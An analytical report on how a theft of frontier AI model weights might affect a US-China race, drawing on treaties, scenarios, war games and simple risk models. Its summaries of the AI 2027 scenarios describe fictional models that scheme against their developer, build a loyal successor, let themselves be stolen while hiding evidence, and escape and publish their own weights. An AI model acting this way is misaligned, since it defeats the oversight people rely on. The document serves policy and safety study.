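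The last promise is the easiest to check, since training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Barnett's proposed system would move all but the smallest clusters into monitored data centres, track newly made chips and ban training above a set amount of computing. If neither side trusted the monitoring, each could switch off its chips and let the other's inspectors confirm it, but it would then lose the use of its models.

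An agreement after a theft would therefore do better to focus on the next model than on the stolen one, but it would work only for a limited time. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years at the slowest of these rates, and fewer than 30 at the fastest. Barnett therefore expects a pause of more than a few months to also need limits on research, which are harder to enforce if AI systems do the research. A stolen model that automates AI research would make the agreement much harder to maintain.

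Barnett cites as a precedent the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep distrust. After a theft, though, the victim would have to let inspectors from the state that robbed it into the buildings where it keeps its next model. Monitoring devices that both sides had tested in advance would reduce the risk to that model, but Barnett notes that existing devices are still prototypes and might not withstand a determined state.

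On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The employees' support for such tools could matter after a theft, when executives and officials would be under pressure to speed up. But the tools would have to be ready by then, since two governments in a fresh dispute over a theft would struggle to develop them together.

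### Talks between Washington and Beijing in late 2026

The two governments had begun talking about AI safety before any publicly confirmed weight theft, and they agreed to new talks at a summit in Beijing in May. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former officials believed the talks would also give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and weaknesses. Talks are a legal way to learn some of what a thief would learn about a rival, though much less completely.

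At the September summit in Washington, the US and China set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using President Trump's preferred term for AI, while Beijing's announcement calls it the AI Dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, but analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

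On 10 November Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

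Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI security risks and for AI to stay under human control, according to the official Chinese account in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent said afterwards the two had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. He added that this had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. The United States tightened its chip controls the same week.

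The two governments have announced nothing that limits how fast either side trains models, so the talks are only weak evidence that they could agree to slow down. The talks also don't show whether a lead or parity is better for bargaining. Bessent speaks as if the United States is negotiating from a lead, while Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times say that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race.

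The incident channel could still be useful after a theft, because it would let the victim warn the other side without first arranging a summit. Bessent described it as a way for each side to report serious incidents involving its own models. It is unclear whose model a stolen copy would count as, and China would be unlikely to report an accident with a model it denied having. But the United States could report the fault in the original, and Beijing could then test its copy in private.

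## What happens when a theft is played out in scenarios and war games?

No government has publicly had to respond to a theft of model weights, so several groups have tried to work out in advance what one would do. Some have written scenarios, detailed stories of how events might unfold. Others have run war games, in which people play officials, executives or rival governments and a facilitator tells them the results of their decisions.

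Scenarios and war games can show which choices writers or players find natural, but not how likely those choices are. If the president in a scenario orders a cyberattack, that reflects the writers' judgement. Even if nine out of ten groups of players order one in a war game, the result depends on the rules, what the facilitator told them, and who played.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

The best-known scenario that includes a weight theft is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), which drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival DeepCent, which starts about six months behind. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, the story shows roughly what the team considered the single most likely course. Team members' median dates for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most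 of what people can, ranged from 2028 to 2035.

In early 2027 OpenBrain has an unreleased model, Agent-2, that triples the speed of its research on algorithms. OpenBrain shows the model to the government, and a cabinet member suggests nationalising the company. The president's advisers from the technology industry object, so he postpones the decision and adds security terms to OpenBrain's defence contract.

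The new terms come too late to stop China from stealing Agent-2. OpenBrain notices an unusual transfer early one morning and tells the White House, which adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. Their first task is to prevent another theft. The president also authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, but these do no serious immediate damage. By then, China has moved 40% of its AI computing power into a guarded zone with no outside connections. Both countries move forces around Taiwan, which makes more than 80% of America's AI chips.

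In May the government tightens its controls further, requiring security clearances for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models. Some foreigners and people with suspect politics lose their access or their jobs, and so do employees who sympathise with AI safety, because officials fear they might leak information. These removals barely slow the company, since AI now does most of the work, but they exclude some of the people most likely to object to what comes next.

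In the story, the theft never leads OpenBrain to cut its tests or move staff away from safety work. The company wanted to beat both China and its American competitors long before the theft. The theft adds to the sense of an arms race, but its main effect on OpenBrain's caution comes seven months later.

### Two months of lead and a 6–4 vote

By August, DeepCent is using the stolen model in its research and trails OpenBrain by only two months. In September, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company. They ask to shelve the model while they investigate. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial, and they fear that a pause would let China take the lead.

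A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo in October. The government then sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. The committee hears the same argument as before, that America would lose its two-month lead if it slowed down, unless the government could sabotage the Chinese project, probably by physical attack, or quickly negotiate a treaty. The people arguing against a pause consider both options extreme and unlikely.

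The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and Agent-4 secretly builds a successor that is loyal to it. Superintelligence arrives by December, and in 2030 AI kills almost everyone.

In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, the vote is 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, shuts down Agent-4 and trains a less capable model whose reasoning people can read. By December DeepCent has caught up with OpenBrain. Meanwhile, the president uses the Defense Production Act to close the projects of five American competitors and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50%. China wants both sides to slow down, but neither trusts the technical checks enough to reach an agreement at that stage.

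In the slowdown ending, caution uses up OpenBrain's whole two-month lead. If OpenBrain had still been six months ahead, it could have taken the same precautions and kept a lead of about four months. The loss of that margin is the clearest harm the theft does in the story. But the authors thought a committee facing the same two-month lead could plausibly vote either way, so they did not treat the theft as making a race inevitable. OpenBrain is rescued by a fivefold advantage in computing power, which the theft didn't affect.

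The theft also matters less if domestic competition counts. *AI 2027* puts OpenBrain's American competitors three to nine months behind at the start. If the closest had stayed three months behind, OpenBrain's executives could have cited it as a rival even without the theft, and it would have been only one month further back than DeepCent. But the executives worry almost entirely about China, so the theft matters more to them than the one-month difference suggests.

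### Why China steals only one model

Readers asked why China, after one successful theft, doesn't steal Agent-3 or Agent-4 as well. One of the authors replied online that the choice had been a toss-up and gave two main reasons. First, OpenBrain and the government could quickly and cheaply make another theft much harder, and make it take much longer to prepare. Second, China stays only two or three months behind through 2027, so another copy wouldn't be worth the extra trouble.

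The first reason is plausible for a while. According to an estimate in a footnote to the scenario, one quick change to OpenBrain's data centres would make a similar theft take more than three months, which is a long time when a new model appears every few months. The second reason seems weaker, because in August the story's Chinese leaders expect the gap to grow and some want to try again. Someone who had commented on the scenario before publication later guessed that China would probably have stolen one of the later models too.

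*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, has the US government learn of the theft within a month. A top-priority effort then takes about 12 months to raise OpenBrain's security from SL3 to SL5, the level on RAND's scale meant to stop the most capable states.

These figures rest partly on small polls of participants at security workshops:

- Ten participants put the chance that the government would learn of a 2027 theft within a month at 47%. Dean adjusted this upwards because the government in the scenario is already watching closely.
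- The same ten saw a 33% chance that the government, once it knew China had stolen a model very good at hacking, would urgently bring security up to SL5 within six months.
- In an earlier poll, 15 of 27 respondents doubted that six months would be enough even if AI security became the government's top defence priority, with a budget of more than $100 billion.
- The group of ten put the chance that a government project's 200 top researchers would include a spy or a coerced person at 51%, even if officials had chosen them to avoid this.

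OpenBrain discovers the theft almost at once, so the story leaves out the weeks or months in which a real developer might only suspect a theft. The polled participants thought it slightly more likely than not that the government would take over a month to find out.

Dean's estimates for sabotage also start low. In April 2027, two months after the theft, American attacks reduce the speed-up that DeepCent gets from AI by 3%. The reduction grows to 10% in August and 40% in December, when American AI is much better at hacking. By then, Chinese attacks reduce OpenBrain's speed-up by only 5%. The author who explained the single theft was very unsure whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage. If attackers did, sabotage could slow both projects considerably, as supporters of deterrence by sabotage expect.

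### A second theft that nobody notices

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a closer race between American companies than the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. OpenBrain leads two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, by only a month. China is more than six months behind and, as in *AI 2027*, steals Agent-2 in early 2027.

The White House puts military and intelligence staff into all three companies and adds security terms to their contracts. The companies comply but stay focused on speed, because any company that slowed down would lose to its domestic competitors. This time the story mentions no sabotage or troop movements. The author also did not see the closer race as much of a threat to safety work, noting that OpenBrain had spent only 3% of its computing on alignment in the original story.

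China steals Agent-4 in October. The model, which is heavily involved in OpenBrain's security, lets the theft succeed and hides the evidence because it wants an ally abroad. Later that month, after tests suggest that Agent-4 is probably misaligned, the president orders OpenBrain to shut it down. Officials had worried that a shutdown might lose the race to China, but they don't know that China already has a copy.

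By early November, American intelligence knows that DeepCent has a far better model than it had two months earlier, but doesn't know where the model came from. The United States has fallen behind for the first time. The president uses the Defense Production Act to move most of OpenBrain's computing to Elaris, which has meanwhile absorbed NeuroMorph.

| Theft | Does the government know? | What the government does | What happens to safety work |
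|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, February 2027 | Yes, almost at once | Guards one company, tries sabotage, moves forces near Taiwan | Security checks remove safety sympathisers; the shorter lead becomes an argument against a pause |
| Later scenario, early 2027 | Yes | Guards all three companies | Little changes, because the companies are mostly racing one another |
| Later scenario, October 2027 | No | Nothing at first, then merges computing when China's progress shows | Agent-4 is shut down; the merged project gives 20% of its computing to alignment and control |

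In the October case, the government finds it easier to be careful because it doesn't know about the theft. If the president had known that China had Agent-4, shutting down the American copy would have looked like giving China sole use of the best model in the world. But when China suddenly makes progress, the government reacts much as it might have to news of a theft. A victim that never detects a theft may therefore still react to it, but later and without knowing what its rival has.

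The safety gains from the merger also depend on the author's assumption that Elaris's model is already mostly aligned. The author admits to being more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. If the government had merged everything into a company with a deceptive model, the same order would have given that model more computing power.

The scenario also includes an unusual response to the spread of stolen weights. After the shutdown, Agent-4 escapes from DeepCent and publishes its own weights, and other governments start to consider running it. The US government threatens any that run it with trade restrictions and the expulsion of their diplomats. It also offers to divide 15% of America's AI computing among countries that let American inspectors search their large data centres for Agent-4, and to give those countries access to a better model. More than a dozen countries refuse,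 partly because they would still depend on the United States. The offer applies Banerjee's point about undercutting a thief to governments as well as customers.

### War games about AI races and cyberattacks

War games avoid one weakness of written scenarios by letting players make the choices. The most extensive published experience comes from Intelligence Rising, a game in which participants play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Its designers started with a free-form exercise in 2018 and gave it firmer rules the next year.

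*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games in four years. Races tended to destabilise the simulated world, and cybersecurity played a critical part. International agreements came up repeatedly, but players had trouble making them robust. This fits the idea that rivals may look for a deal when a race becomes dangerous. The paper is much weaker evidence on theft, because it reports facilitators' observations and not a count of what players did after a model was stolen.

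RAND has run a larger programme in a shorter time. Girven reported in October 2025 that its researchers had conducted 52 runs in about a year, each using one of nine crisis scenarios. Each run lasted two hours, and the total of more than 1,400 player hours works out at 13 or 14 players per run. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes how players face an acute crisis that is also a sign of larger changes in AI, while a simulated national security adviser leads the discussion. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) summarise four runs of another scenario, Robot Insurgency, in which players advise the president on how to respond.

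RAND does not appear to have published an exercise about stolen weights. The two-hour format would suit one well, since a few officials would also have to make the first decisions after a theft with little time and poor information. It would be less useful for studying how a laboratory changes its safety work over the following six months.

*AI 2027* assumes that the victim quickly recognises a state operation. In games about other cyber crises, described in a report carried by The Republic of Agora (2025), players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure that a government was behind an attack. One participant wanted both to stall for time and to act forcefully. If nobody knew who had stolen the weights, retaliation like the fictional president's would probably take longer, if it came at all.

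In July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a war game in which a bipartisan group of legislators from two House committees played the American side. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese side. The game, described in CSIS's *Red Kraken*, concerned a crisis over Taiwan in 2027. It did not involve a weight theft, so it is relevant only to how a cyber conflict might escalate after one.

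Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten possible targets, such as ports, railways and the AI systems that plan shipments. A side won a target by placing at least three more tokens there than its opponent. The agent first concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days, while trains and aircraft kept running. When the Americans strengthened their transport hubs, the agent added attacks on commercial logistics software. In the third round, it attacked the data that this software uses to make decisions.

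The agent won time for Beijing without doing lasting damage. If a theft led both countries to move forces around Taiwan, as in *AI 2027*, a few days' delay could matter a great deal to each of them. Such attacks could therefore be tempting even to a government that didn't want a war. But this was one game of three moves. The agent's choices also reflect its training material and may not match what Chinese leaders would do.

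### Whether the authors wrote the race they expected

The strongest criticism of *AI 2027* as evidence about theft is that its plot reflects a prior expectation of a race. The team wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, and added the slowdown later to show a more hopeful outcome. The scenario also assumes the White House would believe it had to keep building stronger AI or lose catastrophically to China, which leaves little room for a theft to make the characters more careful.

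The authors are open about much of this. They say they weren't aiming for a particular ending, and they offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. But the exercises behind the story aren't an independent check if the same group designs and runs them. Kokotajlo thought the later scenario's months of upheaval followed by a grand treaty "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", yet took it seriously because similar things happen quite often in the group's own exercises. The later scenario's author tried two other endings, found problems with both, and settled on one much like the original slowdown. The author couldn't tell whether this reflected something real or a lack of imagination.

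Two of the group's exercises show how much can depend on a single assumption. In one, the American government was unusually competent and worried about AI, and it led an international pause. A participant reported that the humans won easily. In the other, China's government was the competent and worried one, the other human players behaved roughly as expected, and the AI systems won easily. The participant thought this was partly because China has much less leverage. Adding a theft might have led to very different reactions in the two games.

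Real governments have already acted differently from those in the story, though in response to other events. The fictional White House leaves OpenBrain's models running after China steals the best of them, but in June 2026 the real White House forced Anthropic to withdraw two models over a reported workaround. China's approaches about arms control lead nowhere in the story, but in September 2026 the two governments agreed to a regular dialogue on AI. One reader of the later scenario expected much less reaction than in either the story or reality, arguing that officials and the public would hardly care about AI until it was too late.

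Other methods depend less on one group's expectations. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* describes five scenarios that differ along two variables, including whether automated AI research makes capabilities grow rapidly. Readers can then see which conclusions hold only if capabilities grow that way. Theft scenarios could likewise vary how soon the victim finds out and how far ahead it was.

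A game can also work as an experiment if enough people play it. War on the Rocks describes Tantalus, a game about deterrence in which players choose an action and then learn what threats the others have made. Its designers collect data from many players to measure whether deterrence works in cyberspace. A similar game could give every group the same rival with the same capabilities but tell only half of the groups that the rival gained them by theft. Any difference in how the two halves play would then come from news of the theft.

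## Does the victim's reaction add more to the race than the thief's use of the model?

Outside a game, a thief may copy the weights without anyone noticing, and a developer may believe in a theft that never happened, for example because a rival's model gives suspiciously similar answers. That leaves four cases to compare: no theft, an undiscovered theft, a discovered theft and a false alarm.

If a theft goes undiscovered, the victim doesn't react to it, so any change to the race comes from the thief's use of the model. In a false alarm, nobody has a stolen copy, so any change comes from the victim's reaction.

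### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the victim is 8 months ahead of its rival and plans to spend 4 of them on caution time. A theft cuts the lead to 2 months. The thief works as fast as the victim and takes no precautions, so each month the victim waits shortens its lead by a month. If the victim hears of a theft, it waits only 1 month.

| Case | True lead at the start | Caution time | Lead afterwards |
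|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 8 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| Undiscovered theft | 2 months | 4 months | 2 months behind |
| Discovered theft | 2 months | 1 month | 1 month |
| False alarm | 8 months | 1 month | 7 months |

If the theft goes undiscovered, the victim loses its lead but doesn't cut any safety work. If the victim discovers the theft, it keeps a narrow lead but gives up 3 months of safety work. In a false alarm, the developer gives up the same 3 months and gains very little, since it would have finished 4 months ahead anyway.

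The two effects on the victim's final lead can be added together. The theft shortens the lead by 6 months and the victim's haste restores 3, so a discovered theft leaves the victim with a lead 3 months shorter than if there had been no theft. But lead and caution matter mainly because they affect the chance of a disaster, and the two effects on that chance don't add up in the same way.

### Why the two effects can't simply be added

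Suppose the chance of disaster depends on how long the first developer to finish the next model spent on caution. It is 10% after 4 months, 25% after 1 month and 40% after none. These numbers are also invented.

If there is no theft, the chance is 10%. An undiscovered theft raises it to 40%, because the reckless thief finishes first. If the theft is discovered, or there is a false alarm, the victim finishes first after 1 month of caution, so the chance is 25%.

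The theft alone therefore adds 30 percentage points and the false alarm alone adds 15, but a discovered theft adds only 15, not the sum of 45. By hurrying, the victim stops the thief from finishing first, which cancels much of the theft's effect. How the 15 points are divided between the theft and the reaction depends on which one the calculation introduces first.

| Order of counting | Due to the theft | Due to the reaction | Total |
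|---|---|---|---|
| Theft first, then reaction | +30 | −15 | +15 |
| Reaction first, then theft | 0 | +15 | +15 |
| Average of the two | +15 | 0 | +15 |

Bank forecasters have the same problem when several inputs change at once. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) notes that changing the inputs one at a time accounts for the whole difference in any order, but the order affects how much is attributed to each input. Its solution is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each input's contribution over all possible orders. Gan did this for racing laboratories, which hurry because they want to win a commercial prize and because each bears only part of the risk it creates. Removing the prize first closed over 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between a race and a common rule, but the prize's average share over both orders was 65%.

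Averaging is less helpful for a theft. In the example, it gives the reaction a share of zero, which could suggest that the reaction doesn't matter, even though it adds 15 points in one order and removes 15 in the other.

Epidemiologists have a method that keeps the shared part separate. *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke* asks how far smoking causes strokes by way of wider venules, which are small veins. It divides the effect of smoking into four parts, and the same division works for a theft:

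- The theft adds 30 points by itself.
- The alarm that the theft sets off would add 15 points even if there were no thief.
- The combination removes 30 points, because haste can only prevent a thief's victory if there is a thief.
- Alarms that would have gone off anyway contribute nothing here, since the example has no false alarms unless somebody assumes one.

The third part, called mediated interaction, is as large as the direct effect. In *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) observe that researchers often treat it as a nuisance, and argue that it can provide important information. For a theft, it measures how far the victim's reaction counters the thief, which is what a victim would most want to know.

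The most useful comparison depends on the decision. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing theft should compare what would happen without a theft to what would happen after one, including the victim's reaction. Executives who know of a theft should compare hurrying with carrying on as planned. If they only suspect one, they have to consider both options, each with and without a theft. In the example, keeping the 4 months of caution means a 40% chance of disaster if the theft is real and 10% if it isn't, while hurrying means 25% either way. Hurrying is therefore safer only if they think a theft is more likely than not.

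### The thief's computing power

The example assumed that the thief works as fast as the victim. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a formula that allows for a slower rival. The paper models two countries, one of which stops while the other carries on, and does not consider theft. If the follower relies only on its own research, it draws level after this many months:

T = (1/γ) × ln[1 + (1 − e^(−γL)) / κ]

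Here *L* is the lead in months and γ is the growth rate of research capacity, which Gan assumes doubles every year. The last term, κ, is the follower's research capacity divided by the leader's. Gan assumes that quadrupling the number of chips only doubles the speed of research, so κ is the square root of the follower's share of the leader's computing power.

Putting the leads from the worked example into the formula shows how long the victim could stand still before the thief drew level.

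| Thief's computing power, compared with the victim's | With the original 8-month lead | With the 2-month lead after a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5.5 months | 1.8 months |
| A tenth | 13.4 months | 5.1 months |
| A hundredth | 26.8 months | 12.8 months |

A victim that is unaware of the theft and waits 4 months loses its lead only if the thief has more than about 18% of the victim's computing power. According to the 2025 estimate given earlier, the United States had about ten times as much computing power as China. At that ratio, the victim would still be ahead after 4 months, and the chance of disaster would stay at 10%. If the victim discovered the theft and hurried, the chance would rise to 25%, and its reaction would account for the whole increase. If the thief had as much computing power as the victim, the same reaction would lower the chance from 40% to 25%.

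The ratio between two countries may be a poor guide to a particular theft, though. A state can concentrate its chips in one project, as China does in *AI 2027*, while the victim has only one American company's share. The formula also leaves out what the follower learns from the leader. In Gan's main case, this learning accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at first, but fades as the gap closes. A follower that starts six months behind in that case needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, so the leader can still pause for longer than the length of its lead.

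### Whose model causes the disaster

Gan also estimates which country's AI would cause a catastrophe. The estimate starts from an illustrative 75% chance of catastrophe when one country develops AI at full speed. If two countries race, the combined chance is 80%, with 67 percentage points coming from the leader's AI and 13 from the follower's. On these figures, if the victim races, its own next model is more likely to cause a catastrophe than the thief's.

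Caution can also backfire, depending on when it comes. Gan tests a monthly ceiling on risk and a rule that makes developers do their research with an older model, much like the waiting period Amodei proposed. Without a rival, these rules lower the 75% to 65% and 68% respectively. With a rival racing, they raise the combined chance from 80% to 97% and 87%. Both rules slow the leader mainly near the end, when AI is most capable and dangerous, which lets the follower catch up. A developer that followed such a rule without knowing that a rival had its model would be in a similar position.

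Pausing for 12 months at the beginning to do safety research lowers the combined chance to 29%. Early caution therefore seems much safer than late caution if there may be an undiscovered thief.

All these figures assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes, perhaps because it can then protect everyone from the follower's AI. If the follower stays dangerous until it also finishes, the chance of catastrophe is 99% in a race and 94% with the 12-month pause. The victim's choices then make little difference, because the follower's project is so dangerous by itself. Nobody knows whether the first country could neutralise the follower's AI, and this may matter more to the comparison than anything else here.

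The possibility that the loser causes the disaster also changes how careful each side is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager describe two opposite effects in a summary of their model of technology races. The weaker side takes more care because its choices matter even if it loses. But each side also gets less of the benefit from its own precautions, so it takes fewer of them. The second effect is stronger in their model.

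### The age of the model and the size of the first lead

A stolen model that soon goes out of date gives the thief little, but the victim may react just as strongly. Suppose free models match the stolen one after four months, and the victim discovers the theft only then. If the victim hurries, it gives up caution to counter an advantage the thief no longer has, which is almost as wasteful as reacting to a false alarm. The exception is a model that speeds up AI research, because the thief keeps whatever it built during those four months. High running costs, which Ord emphasised, also reduce the thief's gain but may not weaken the victim's reaction.

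The thief gains more when the victim has a longer lead. If the theft cuts a 24-month lead to 2 months, the thief gains 22 months. The victim's reaction can only remove caution that the victim had planned, so it adds little to the race if the developer already meant to release its model as soon as possible. After the theft in *AI 2027*, the fictional company does not cut any safety tests at first, because it was already hurrying. The reaction can be the larger effect only if the victim had intended to use its lead for safety work and then gave that up.

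A theft can also make the thief take risks it would otherwise have avoided. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Stolen weights could let it catch up. If so, its recklessness is part of the direct effect, and the victim staying calm would do little to prevent it.

### Who else hears of it

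If only the developer and a few officials know of the theft, the reaction stays fairly small. News of a public theft also reaches competitors, legislators and other governments, and each may respond.

A public false alarm would be particularly hard to undo. The American atomic bomb project is a partial precedent. Emery-Xu and colleagues say it put development ahead of safety partly because of uncertainty about Germany. By the end of 1944, American investigators in Europe had learned that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the project continued. By then it had factories, staff and a purpose that no longer depended on Germany. A laboratory that had moved its safety researchers to other work and promised investors an earlier release might also continue after learning that the alarm was false.

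The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han slightly supports this worry. Players who made an unsafe choice in the first round were more likely to make unsafe choices later, though the link weakened when the analysis controlled for more of what happened in between.

The victim's reaction can spread to its domestic rivals. If the victim speeds up and two American competitors follow, three laboratories have less time for caution because of one theft. Gan finds that each laboratory races harder as the number of competitors grows, and a thief with a frontier model is in effect one more competitor. The companies have no agreement that would slow them down. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six large AI and chip companies joined on 29 September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits, but it has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

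But if American competitors were already only a month behind the victim, the victim had little caution left to give up. A theft would then make little difference, as in the AI Futures Project's later scenario. The reaction can do the most harm when the victim leads everyone by a wide margin.

### How hard alignment is

The harm from losing three months of caution depends on how much safety work would have been done in that time. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research cuts the danger of every later model to 36% of what it would have been. At the same rate, losing three months leaves the danger about 29% higher. This adds between one and two percentage points to a 5% chance of disaster, and about nine points to a 50% chance.

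If alignment turns out to be easy, the victim's haste does little harm. Who controls the most capable AI then matters more, so the thief's use of the model has a larger effect than the victim's reaction. People who worry about a government or company using AI to seize power may even welcome a second holder of the model, as one participant in the online debate about weight security suggested. If alignment is so hard that a few months make no difference, the reaction again does little extra harm, because the disaster would probably have happened anyway. The reaction is most harmful between these extremes, when 4 months of work would make a model much safer but 1 month would not.

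The difficulty of alignment also affects whether the victim hurries. Fudenberg and Koh find that companies are more willing to pace themselves when the risk of disaster is higher, but less willing when safety research progresses slowly. A hard alignment problem could mean both higher risk and slower research, so the greater danger would not necessarily make a victim more careful.

### Harms that need no race

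A thief can do a lot of damage without building a better model. A criminal group could use the copy for fraud or break-ins, and an army could use it to plan operations or find flaws in an enemy's networks. These harms are part of the direct effect, and a shortage of chips hinders them much less than it hinders training a better model.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) cites estimates from Britain's AI Security Institute of the cost of running a model through a long exercise on a simulated network. At advertised prices, a run cost about $85 with a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Running a very large model privately takes more equipment. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 linked chips for Kimi K3, which a state could easily obtain but which is far more than a lone hacker could.

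Some participants in the online debate think the worst misuse would take only brief access to the model, enough to get knowledge of a dangerous weapon. Another replied that such harms, though serious, are far smaller than the risk of human extinction from AI itself. A reader who agrees with that reply will care mostly about the race, and so about when the victim hurries. A reader more worried about cyberattacks and weapons will usually find the thief's use of the model more important.

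The victim's warnings can reduce these harms, but a lockdown can increase them by taking the model away from defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's systems in July 2026, the commercial models it tried first refused to analyse the real attack data. According to Commey, Hugging Face finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Tighter restrictions after a theft could lead commercial models to refuse more defenders' requests, while the thief could use the stolen copy without any refusals.

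### Adapting a model of open release

Commey considers whether a developer should publish the weights of a model that can be used for both attack and defence, starting from the premise that withholding a model delays only people who can't get an equally good one elsewhere. Theft is one way to get such a model, along with distillation, independent development and other developers' releases.

The basic formula transfers well to a theft. Commey assumes that each actor has a constant chance per unit of time, λ, of getting an adequate substitute. If publication gives the actor a capability worth *q*, the expected gain that remains after time *t* is:

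gain = q × e^(−λt)

A theft is like a release to a single actor. If the thief would otherwise have waited four months on average for a comparable model, which is about the recent lag of open-weight models, 37% of the gain from the theft remains after four months and 5% after a year. Commey uses a slower rate for illustration, with a capable adversary needing a little over a year on average. At that rate, 39% of the gain remains after a year.

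Publication also helps defenders who had no other access, whereas a theft helps only the thief. If the thief then leaks the copy, small-time criminals gain almost all of *q*, because they had hardly any other way to get such a model. The direct effect therefore depends heavily on whether a state that steals a model keeps the copy to itself.

Commey also considers a state that already has an adequate substitute, possibly through theft. Withholding the model no longer deprives that state of anything, but it may still deprive defenders. Publishing the model with safeguards is then better than controlled access if:

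Δb + Δh − Δm > ρ × ΔI

The left side adds the other benefits of publication (Δb) to the harm that defenders prevent (Δh) and subtracts the extra misuse by criminals (Δm). On the right, ΔI is the one-time loss from an irreversible release, and ρ is the discount rate. A theft makes this condition easier to meet, because keeping the weights secret now achieves less. Publication would be close to the opposite of a lockdown, but it would also give the model to every other rival, and the formula has no term for the race that could follow. A victim could get much of the benefit more safely by giving trusted defenders access to its own copy.

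Commey's model can't be used to answer the main question because of the same gap. Each actor chooses how hard to seek a substitute without responding to the others, and the developer already has its finished model, so it has no caution time to lose. The model can be used to estimate the harm from a thief's misuse, but covering the reaction would require a victim that changes its plans when it learns of the theft. Commey leaves modeling how the actors respond to one another to later work. Even with that addition, the answer would depend heavily on values nobody has measured. Commey's ranking of policies changes considerably with the ranges chosen for the inputs.

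### Is it worse to discover a theft than not to know?

Armstrong and colleagues found that more information can make a race more dangerous, which suggests that a victim might do less harm if it never found out about the theft. In the worked example, this is true if the thief has a tenth of the victim's computing power, but not if it has as much as the victim.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager think such races to the bottom are less likely than Armstrong and colleagues' model implies. If luck plays even a moderate part in who succeeds, a developer that cuts its precautions gains only a slightly better chance of winning, which isn't worth the added risk of an accident. A theft could still produce such a race if the stolen model can improve itself quickly, since a small advantage might then decide who wins.

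There is also a general reason to doubt that ignorance of the theft is better. A victim that cared only about avoiding disaster and judged the thief correctly could always learn of the theft and keep to its old plan. Discovery makes matters worse only if the victim overestimates the thief, cares more about winning than about the shared danger, or lets the news reach others who overreact. All three are plausible, but a government can address each, for instance by estimating how many chips the thief has before it asks anyone to speed up.

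A victim has to know about a theft to stop the next one. In the worked example, a thief that is still inside the network can copy the next model as well, and the 4 months of safety work on that model will have given the victim no lasting lead. Gan's results suggest how large the benefit of better security could be. Halving the rate at which knowledge passes to the follower lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. If the leader uses the extra time for a longer pause, the chance of catastrophe falls from 29% to 18%. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which is closer to what chip controls do, lowers the chance only to 24%. Gan doesn't estimate what either measure would cost.

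Prompt discovery can also discourage companies from advancing in secret. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies may hold back because advancing secretly would set off a race once rivals noticed. If the risk is high, they can hold back however long detection takes. At moderate levels of risk, this works only if rivals notice soon enough, so companies would show less restraint if victims never discovered thefts.

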